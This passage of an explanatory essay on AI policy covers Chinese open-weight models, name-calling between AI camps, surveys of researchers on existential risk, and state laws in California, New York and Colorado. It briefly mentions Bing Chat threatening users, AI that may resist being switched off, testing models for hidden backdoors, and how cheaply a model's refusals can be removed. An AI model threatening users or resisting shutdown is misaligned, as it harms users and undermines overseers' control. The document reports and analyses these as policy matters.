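This weakened the safety case for restricting American open models. An attacker can download K3 whatever Congress decides, so a similar American model would add little risk. The argument doesn't apply to a model much stronger than anything already available. Amodei concluded that a ban on Chinese models would achieve little because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He added that safety testing would have to be global to work, which means China's government would have to agree to it.

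Dean Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, responded to the arrival of K3 by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". But OpenAI itself signed the letter in defence of such models the same month.

The debate now concerns a model's nationality as well as its openness. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine. An article in Just Security, a website on national security law, proposes standards that any model could meet, American or foreign, open or closed. Models would be tested for hidden backdoors, weak resistance to hijacking and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. The article predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Open-source advocates could support such tests, since outsiders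 can run many of them on downloaded models.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the American government had not banned these models by mid-October but was restricting them in other ways, including by limiting government purchases. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the American government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. If those developers fall behind, the open-source community will depend more on American companies for strong models. OpenAI and Google supported the letter but keep their best models closed.

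## Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

Open-source advocates would let anyone with the skill inspect a model. But an official who has to decide whether a model is dangerous still needs to know whose judgment to trust, and no licence or degree identifies an expert on AI risk. The communities fight over who counts as an expert partly by insulting each other and partly by polling researchers.

### Names for the other side

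An insult can be boundary-work, because people who believe somebody is hysterical, corrupt or ignorant can ignore what that person says about AI without checking it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in a debate that has turned tribal.

In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone on internet forums who expected society to collapse when oil ran short. By 2023, investors and open-source developers were using it for anyone who feared extinction from AI. They mainly use it to attack the target's sanity, by suggesting that the gloom came before the evidence. Some ethics researchers use it to attack competence instead. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna pair doomers with "boosters" and accuse both of exaggerating what AI can do. Safety researchers had made the label easy to apply by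 asking each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe. A few people have adopted the name, including Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who wants a pause in AI development and hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*.

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. Its supporters use the word to attack the motives of both safety and ethics researchers, suggesting that they dislike progress. The word also echoes "incel", a term for resentful single men. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) similarly lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among its enemies' ideas.

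The founders of e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism" and a pun on "effective altruism", chose the label "accelerationist" for themselves. The British theorist Benjamin Noys had popularised "accelerationism" around 2010 as a criticism of writers who wanted to speed capitalism up. Safety researchers who call somebody an accelerationist usually mean that the person is reckless or greedy, but the word also describes a policy that person openly supports. That makes it the fairest of these labels, although violent far-right groups also use it for attempts to hasten society's collapse.

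Safety advocates sometimes call their critics "AI deniers", a phrase modelled on "climate denier". It implies that critics can't understand the evidence or, sometimes, that they won't acknowledge it. The phrase covers people who deny that AI is capable and people who deny that it is dangerous. The first position has become harder to defend, since anyone can check it by using a current model, but no comparable test settles the second. Field prefers the milder "AI risk skepticism", but compares it with the scepticism about climate science that delayed action on warming. The comparison assumes a scientific consensus that AI researchers don't have.

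"Woke AI" comes from the American right. Musk complained in December 2022 that training AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and President Trump put the phrase in the title of an executive order in July 2025. Critics apply it to chatbots and to the people who try to reduce bias in them, whom they accuse of passing off politics as expertise. Sometimes the critics point to a real fault. In February 2024, Google's image generator depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. But Sacks has also used the phrase against Anthropic, whose warnings are mostly about catastrophe. Like TESCREAL, the acronym that Gebru and Torres coined, "woke AI" is used to attack people's motives without addressing their arguments.

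### Four surveys

The 2024 survey that Alexander cited against the theory of a corporate plot covered 1,580 AI researchers. More than half would count as doomers if the word means anyone who gives extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Katja Grace, who has run the survey four times since 2016, explains its methods in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk.

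O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London provide the opposing evidence. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked thousands of researchers to name their greatest worry, and hardly any named extinction. They call the result a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

Field looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again.

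| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 researchers with papers at major AI conferences | 15% in the similar 2023 survey | Probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Over half gave at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of recent AI papers | 4.3% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
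| Field, 2025 | 111 people, mostly academics | 10% | How well they knew eight concepts, and whether they agreed with nine statements | 63% did not know "instrumental convergence" |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts, in three rounds | None that would make a panel representative | Probability of different levels of harm from 24 risks within five years | 18 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe |

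A survey about catastrophe may attract people who already worry about it. To limit this, AI Impacts describes the subject in its invitations only as "the future of AI progress", pays respondents and sends many reminders. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Far fewer took part in 2024, so unless AI Impacts invited fewer people, a smaller share replied.

Wording also affects answers, so AI Impacts gives different versions of some questions to random groups and compares the results. IFLScience reports that in 2023 between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording. The majority in 2024 is therefore not a dramatic change.

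Some sceptics refuse to take part in surveys about AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the 2023 survey because of its "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts inferred from a small informal poll that about a tenth of non-respondents may have stayed away because of their opinions.

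Suppose that is right, that the objectors would all have put the risk at zero, and that the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did. At the 2023 response rate, the objectors would make up 8.5 per cent of everyone invited. Including them would lower the median only to about the 45th percentile of the current answers, which AI Impacts says is still 5 per cent. But it could eliminate a narrow majority. If 52 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, that share would fall to about 48 per cent.

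The UCL survey has a weaker sample. O'Donovan and colleagues sent invitations in English to 99,516 authors and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts also criticises them for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys because the respondents had not ticked a consent form. Requiring consent is ordinary ethical practice, but the exclusions further reduced an already small response.

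They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, but "alignment and control" (4.0), "advanced AI" (2.0) and "disempowerment" (1.0) were separate categories. AI Impacts' question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Together, the four categories account for at most 10.4 per cent of answers, about the same as malicious use. Only 4.5 per cent named bias, the subject on which the ethics community built much of its reputation, and nobody concludes from this that researchers think bias is unimportant.

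### How one person can give both answers

A speech recognition researcher might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a 90 per cent chance that AI-written propaganda will damage an election in her country within two years. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, she would write 10 and be in the majority. If the UCL team asked what one thing worried her most, she would write "propaganda", and they would count her under misinformation.

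She has been honest both times. Her greatest worry depends on how soon she expects the harm, how sure she is of it and how easily she can picture it, as well as on how many people it would hurt. Another researcher could give extinction a 1 per cent chance and still name it as their greatest worry, because nothing else would be as bad.

The two results can also be consistent across a whole population. Suppose the same researchers answered both surveys, 52 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, and 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Then at least 93 per cent of the first group must have named something else. With the broader figure of 10.4 per cent, the minimum is 80 per cent. Either is possible, since each person gave only one answer and there were 51 categories.

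Field's survey is direct evidence that people combine these views. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The UCL survey is therefore good evidence that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it can't show that they consider extinction unlikely. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, goes too far in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering that the survey "suggests not". Karanam also points out that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

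AI Impacts' result has the opposite limit, because researchers who give a 10 per cent chance may still not want governments to put extinction first. A safety advocate could tell the speech researcher to worry more about a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, and she might reply that the 10 per cent was a guess. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The forecasts do change a lot. According to IFLScience, researchers in 2023 expected human-level AI between 13 and 48 years sooner than a similar group had expected fourteen months earlier. Grace accepts that the answers are rough estimates, but defends asking for them because many people had assumed that nobody working on AI was worried.

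### A panel of risk experts

Saeri and colleagues avoided choosing between the two questions by asking for probabilities across 24 risks. Their panel judged the most severe to be dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. That list includes worries from both the ethics and the safety communities. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. Even with practical safeguards, it put five risks above 10 per cent, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment.

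"Catastrophe" has a much lower threshold here than in AI Impacts' question. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, roughly what Hurricane Katrina cost in 2005. Reporting the 21.5 per cent as a chance of extinction would therefore be a serious error.

The figures also look too high when taken together. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the other six each had a 5 per cent chance, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 89 per cent. The real figure would be lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Still, few of the experts can have been that confident of a catastrophe.

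Averaging probably explains part of the problem. The panel's figures are means, and a few very high answers can raise a mean sharply. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment in 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent but the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief. The figures are more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating how likely each one is.

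Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though it did not influence the analysis. Many panellists are also co-authors, and some may work for organisations with an interest in AI policy. A different panel of 272 people might have ranked the risks differently.

### Does ignorance explain scepticism?

Field's survey gives safety researchers a convenient explanation for why other experts disagree with them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who answered tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control and switch off or as an agent that may resist.

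The respondents who worried least also knew least about the safety field's ideas. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which can't be right if 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.) Field infers that a gap in "safety literacy" influences how experts judge the risk, and that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts.

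But people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43 per cent of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook term for adjusting a model until it makes few errors on its training data, though many of them presumably do this in their work. Someone could likewise have thought hard about whether a machine would resist being switched off without having come across the phrase "instrumental convergence".

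The cause could also run the other way. A researcher who thinks the danger is far-fetched has little reason to read about it, and people who already worry are more likely to seek it out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent for extinction or disempowerment before anyone had spoken. The question was worded slightly differently from the one in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and the event took place more than two years later, but those differences are unlikely to explain the tenfold gap between the two results.

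Most of Field's safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that Field also belonged to. They had chosen to study the subject, so a link between knowledge and concern was almost certain to appear. There were also very few of them. Their average scores are all whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven people answered those questions.

Larger and more careful studies count against Field's explanation. In AI Impacts' survey, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by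 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much, even though the sceptics by then knew the arguments well.

Field included an experiment that could separate cause from effect. Respondents read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and then rated the same statements again. With about 28 people per passage, the experiment could detect only large changes in opinion, and reading a short passage is a poor substitute for taking a course.

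Field's advice still makes sense for some respondents. Thirty-five per cent agreed that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly. An expert who advises a government ought to know the main argument against this view, even if they reject it.

### Who knows what

None of the four surveys explains why a machine-learning researcher's opinion about extinction should count for more than anyone else's. People who build AI often assume that it should. *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, the July petition for ways to slow automated AI research, describes itself as a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* likewise identifies the speaker by employer.

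People who build AI models know things that outsiders don't, because they see the models before release and watch them fail. But this experience can't settle the larger dispute over how dangerous AI is, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same body of work and still disagree. It also doesn't make people good at forecasting. Stephanie Chan, who signed the petition after a decade in AI, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions.

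People with a record of accurate forecasts have done no better on AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, AI specialists gave a median chance of about 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The tournament also asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the chance at about 9 per cent and the superforecasters at about 2 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One question isn't enough to rank the two groups, but the result is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction as more expert.

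Safety specialists know the arguments and experiments best, but their near-agreement that the risk is serious is weak evidence because people usually join the field after becoming convinced. Similarly, most theologians believe in God, but few atheists would accept that as proof. The same caution applies when ethics researchers agree that present harms matter most.

The UCL team draws on the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people one step removed from research tend to be surer about it than those who do it. In an earlier report on the survey, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), the team complained that a few powerful voices, including company leaders, evangelists and "self-proclaimed 'experts'", were drowning out other researchers. This complaint is also boundary-work, because it moves authority away from famous individuals and towards ordinary researchers,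 whose answers social scientists then collect and interpret. Karanam's finding that existential risk came up about equally often in universities and in industry also fits Collins's idea poorly, since people in companies are often closer to the most advanced systems.

People who live with a system's decisions have another kind of knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carrying radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Government scientists expected the sheep to be safe within weeks because they had studied clay soils, which lock caesium away. But the hills are largely peat, which doesn't lock it away, and restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had also ignored what farmers knew about the local land and how sheep graze on it.

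Engineers can take too narrow a view of expertise. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers on machine-learning systems whose developers had consulted experts. The papers often left "expert" undefined, and the developers seldom looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certificates. They mostly used experts for textbook knowledge, for example to label data. Díaz and Smith found the papers by searching titles for phrases such as "domain expert", so they would have missed projects that used other terms for the people they consulted.

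Being affected by a system doesn't make someone an expert on everything about it. Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the Cumbrian farmers were experts because of what they knew, and that merely suffering the consequences gives people a political right to be heard but not expertise. A man wrongly accused of benefit fraud because of an algorithm knows what the letter said and how long the appeal took. He doesn't know how often the algorithm is wrong, but an auditor with the records can work that out. Neither is especially qualified to say whether a future model could escape human control.

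Officials therefore need different experts for different parts of the problem. Evaluators can say what a model does in tests, biologists can judge whether its advice would help someone make a virus, and social scientists can study what happens when an office starts using it. Foreign-policy specialists also claim expertise. Brandt and Segal, at the Council on Foreign Relations, surveyed 350 of them on who will control frontier AI by 2035. The respondents agreed that nobody is ready to govern it but disagreed about almost everything else.

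How much risk to accept is a question of values, and technical knowledge gives nobody more say in it. In the UCL survey, 9 per cent of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Researchers may have become more cautious since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But officials who let researchers decide are relying on people who expect to gain more from AI than the public does. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged the general public and AI users to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks.

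## What did the contest do to state laws in California, New York and Colorado?

State legislators had to act before the three communities agreed on who was an expert. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was based on the AI safety community's view of AI risk, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination the same year, based on the ethics community's view, then postponed it and replaced it before any company had to comply with it.

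### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, which would be adjusted for inflation.

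The duties concerned "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which served as a rough test of marginal risk.

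Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

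If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on that computing could be fined up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, in addition to damages.

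The rules for modified open models were the hardest part of the bill to draft. If a company published the weights of a covered model, a start-up that spent $200,000 fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) would have no duties under the bill. A firm that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations would become the developer of a new covered model and take on all the duties. Read literally, the bill does not count the start-up's version as a "derivative" of the original, perhaps because of a drafting error.

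The company that published the weights would still have had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications. This was the main difficulty for open release, because anyone can cheaply remove a model's refusals. A developer would have had to ask whether publishing the model was reasonable even with its refusals removed.

### Supporters, opponents and amendments

In August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. They thought the risk was serious enough that the law should require tests, and noted that the leading companies had already promised to run them. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would codify those promises, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. More than 100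 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter of support, and Elon Musk said the state should probably pass the bill.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who built the ImageNet database, wrote that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee, discourage programmers from building on open models and deprive academic researchers of them. She also objected that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Andrew Ng argued that legislators should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, since an electric motor can power a blender or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought the bill rested on an illusory fear of extinction. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI jointly raised concerns about the bill's effect on open source. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of start-ups, while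 OpenAI said Congress should handle the matter. Nancy Pelosi and eight other Californian members of Congress also opposed the bill.

Ethics groups did not share a position on the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which had their own complaints about AI, urged the governor to sign it. Many researchers who studied discrimination thought it did little to address their concerns, with some reason. The nine-member board that would approve its regulations reserved one seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry, AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, and two for academics with AI expertise. No seat was reserved for civil rights or labour, though the Senate Rules Committee could have used its two free appointments for them. In Abbott's terms, the bill offered the safety community a jurisdiction and gave the open-source community a say in it, but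 reserved no place for the ethics community.

Wiener changed the bill several times in the summer of 2024, partly at Anthropic's request.

| Objection | Change |
|---|---|
| As computing got cheaper, the bill would reach small developers | A model had to cost more than $100 million to train |
| Start-ups could not safely adapt open models | Duties for fine-tuning began at $10 million |
| Nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded | The shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled |
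| Engineers could face prison over a safety statement | Civil penalties replaced criminal penalties for perjury |
| No developer can give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | The standard became "reasonable care" |
| A new regulator would write burdensome rules | Wiener dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and kept a board inside an existing agency |
| The state could fine a company before anything went wrong | Fines required actual harm or an imminent threat, though the attorney general could still seek a court order |

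The amendments won over few opponents. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous". Li, Ng, Meta, OpenAI and the venture investors remained opposed. Most of them must therefore have objected mainly to making developers responsible for what a general-purpose model might do, rather than to the bill's details.

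### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because "smaller, specialized models" might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data.

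Newsom's two objections imply that the bill was both too narrow and too broad. A badly chosen threshold can cause both problems, but Newsom did not propose a law for dangerous small models. His complaint about basic functions also fits the bill's text poorly. A company with a covered model would not have needed new approval to let it write recipes, because the duties fell on the developer and concerned critical harm.

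Regulating AI by use makes sense for hiring or lending, where the harm comes from an employer's or bank's decision. It helps much less against someone who uses a model to make a virus, since nobody will declare that use to the state. Newsom judged a bill about the safety community's problem by a standard better suited to the ethics community's concerns.

The worry about cheap models was more substantial. Within four months DeepSeek had released R1, and the company said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. That model was not necessarily dangerous, but it showed that a $100 million minimum could miss very capable systems. The state agency could not have fixed this, because it had no power to lower the minimum.

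Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he accepted part of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing, but insisted that any such law be "based on empirical evidence and science". The safety-side blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly told companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This is a fair description of most of the bill's duties, but it omits the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

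### How much evidence does a law need?

Like Newsom, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and fifteen co-authors asked for evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) argued that risks should meet a high standard of proof to justify "highly committal" measures. It called for researchers to classify the risks, measure the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and work out which would suit which circumstances. The co-authors included Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so some prominent members of the ethics community shared this caution.

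Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. When Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. People can also learn little about unprecedented failures from existing evidence. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

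Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with a system, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because a duty to test, document and report produces the missing evidence. They defend thresholds based on computing power or cost in the same way, since the main harm from a wrong threshold is that some company fills in unnecessary forms.

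This is the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' reply, but SB 1047 contained both process rules and a substantive one. The protocol, audits and incident reports were process rules, while the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was substantive. By their reasoning, a critic could fairly have asked for more evidence before supporting the ban, which was also the part of the bill that most threatened open release.

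Their historical comparison is weaker, because similar wording can't show that two arguments are equally bad. They set remarks from the AI debate beside statements by people who resisted action on tobacco in 1965 and on climate change in 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. But the American surgeon general had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was asking for more proof of something already proven. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

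Casper and colleagues also accuse Bommasani's group of concealing its interests. Five of its seventeen members had ties to companies that AI laws might affect, but the article listed only their university posts. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. Li had co-founded the start-up World Labs, and Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded other companies. In October 2024 the group added a note that several members had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the companies.

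The charge is justified, because legislators should not have to look up who employs the people advising them. But "conveniently hidden" goes too far, since Pineau's job at Meta was public knowledge. We also can't tell from the affiliations of five people why the other twelve agreed, or whether the argument is right. The dispute was less hostile than the accusation suggests, too. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Dawn Song, another of the seventeen, for discussing the paper with them.

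The ethics community can face demands for more evidence too. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, who said of the new administration's priorities that there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Researchers had by then been publishing such evidence for years. How much evidence people require evidently depends partly on how much they dislike the proposed law.

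### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier models. Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, was one of its three leaders and so helped direct the advice on the bill's successor. Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of the group's final report, published in June 2025.

The report was closer to Casper's position than the earlier quarrel would suggest. It counted modelling and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harms, and discussed how tobacco companies had withheld what they knew. It recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, outside risk assessment and a system for reporting incidents. It did not endorse any particular bill.

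Wiener used it to write SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It covers at least six of the fifteen measures on Casper and colleagues' list, nearly all of them forms of documentation. It does not ban the release of risky models or require independent audits.

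New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, kept more of SB 1047 than California's law did, including a ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

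| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
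| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Like SB 1047, SB 53 regulates by size. It keeps the same computing threshold and adds a test of the developer's revenue, regardless of whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting. A small company with a dangerous specialised model would escape the law's main duties. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that regulation by size wasn't his principal objection to SB 1047 in 2024. The main change was that a developer no longer risked large damages or a ban on its product.

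The safety community still won legal recognition of the problem it works on and a stream of reports that officials can use. It did not win the power to stop a release, so in Abbott's terms it has an advisory jurisdiction.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, targeted AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It grew out of a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, worked with a Connecticut senator on matching bills. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, then threatened to veto his state's version, and Colorado went ahead alone.

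According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, developers had to document how they trained a system and its risk of discrimination. Deployers, the businesses and agencies that use such systems, had to adopt risk-management policies, review their systems every year, tell people when AI was making an important decision about them, and offer an appeal. The fine was up to $20,000 per violation.

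Governor Jared Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed Colorado's law on 17 May 2024. He objected that it regulated a system's results regardless of intent, as Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reported. But the ethics community had argued that systems can discriminate without anyone intending it. For example, nobody had intended the health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied to shortchange Black patients. Regulating unintended discrimination was not new either, as American employment law has covered some of it since a Supreme Court ruling in 1971.

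Less than four weeks later, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to revise the law. Their letter, State of Colorado (2024), cited local businesses' fears of high costs and lost jobs. It proposed narrowing the definition of AI, reducing the duties of small companies that only use it, and replacing advance disclosure with investigation after the fact.

Agreement in Colorado took two years. More than 150 lobbyists worked on four competing bills during a special session in August 2025, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Consumer groups, unions, educators and some businesses reached a tentative deal on a Sunday. It collapsed by Monday, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be for discrimination. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Rodriguez as saying that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". The Business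 Software Alliance, an industry group, said that the deal "fell short" and that Colorado needed clearer rules. Legislators moved the act's start date from February to June 2026.

Polis then formed a working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders, whose framework became SB 26-189. In April 2026, before legislators introduced the bill, Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law on constitutional grounds. The federal Justice Department moved to join the suit, and a court suspended enforcement. The Senate passed the new bill 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said, in KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

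Colorado removed the duty of care to avoid discrimination, compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. Under the new law, deployers must tell people when a system will materially influence an important decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Deployers must also give anyone who gets a bad outcome a plain explanation within 30 days, and that person can ask to correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision. Until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

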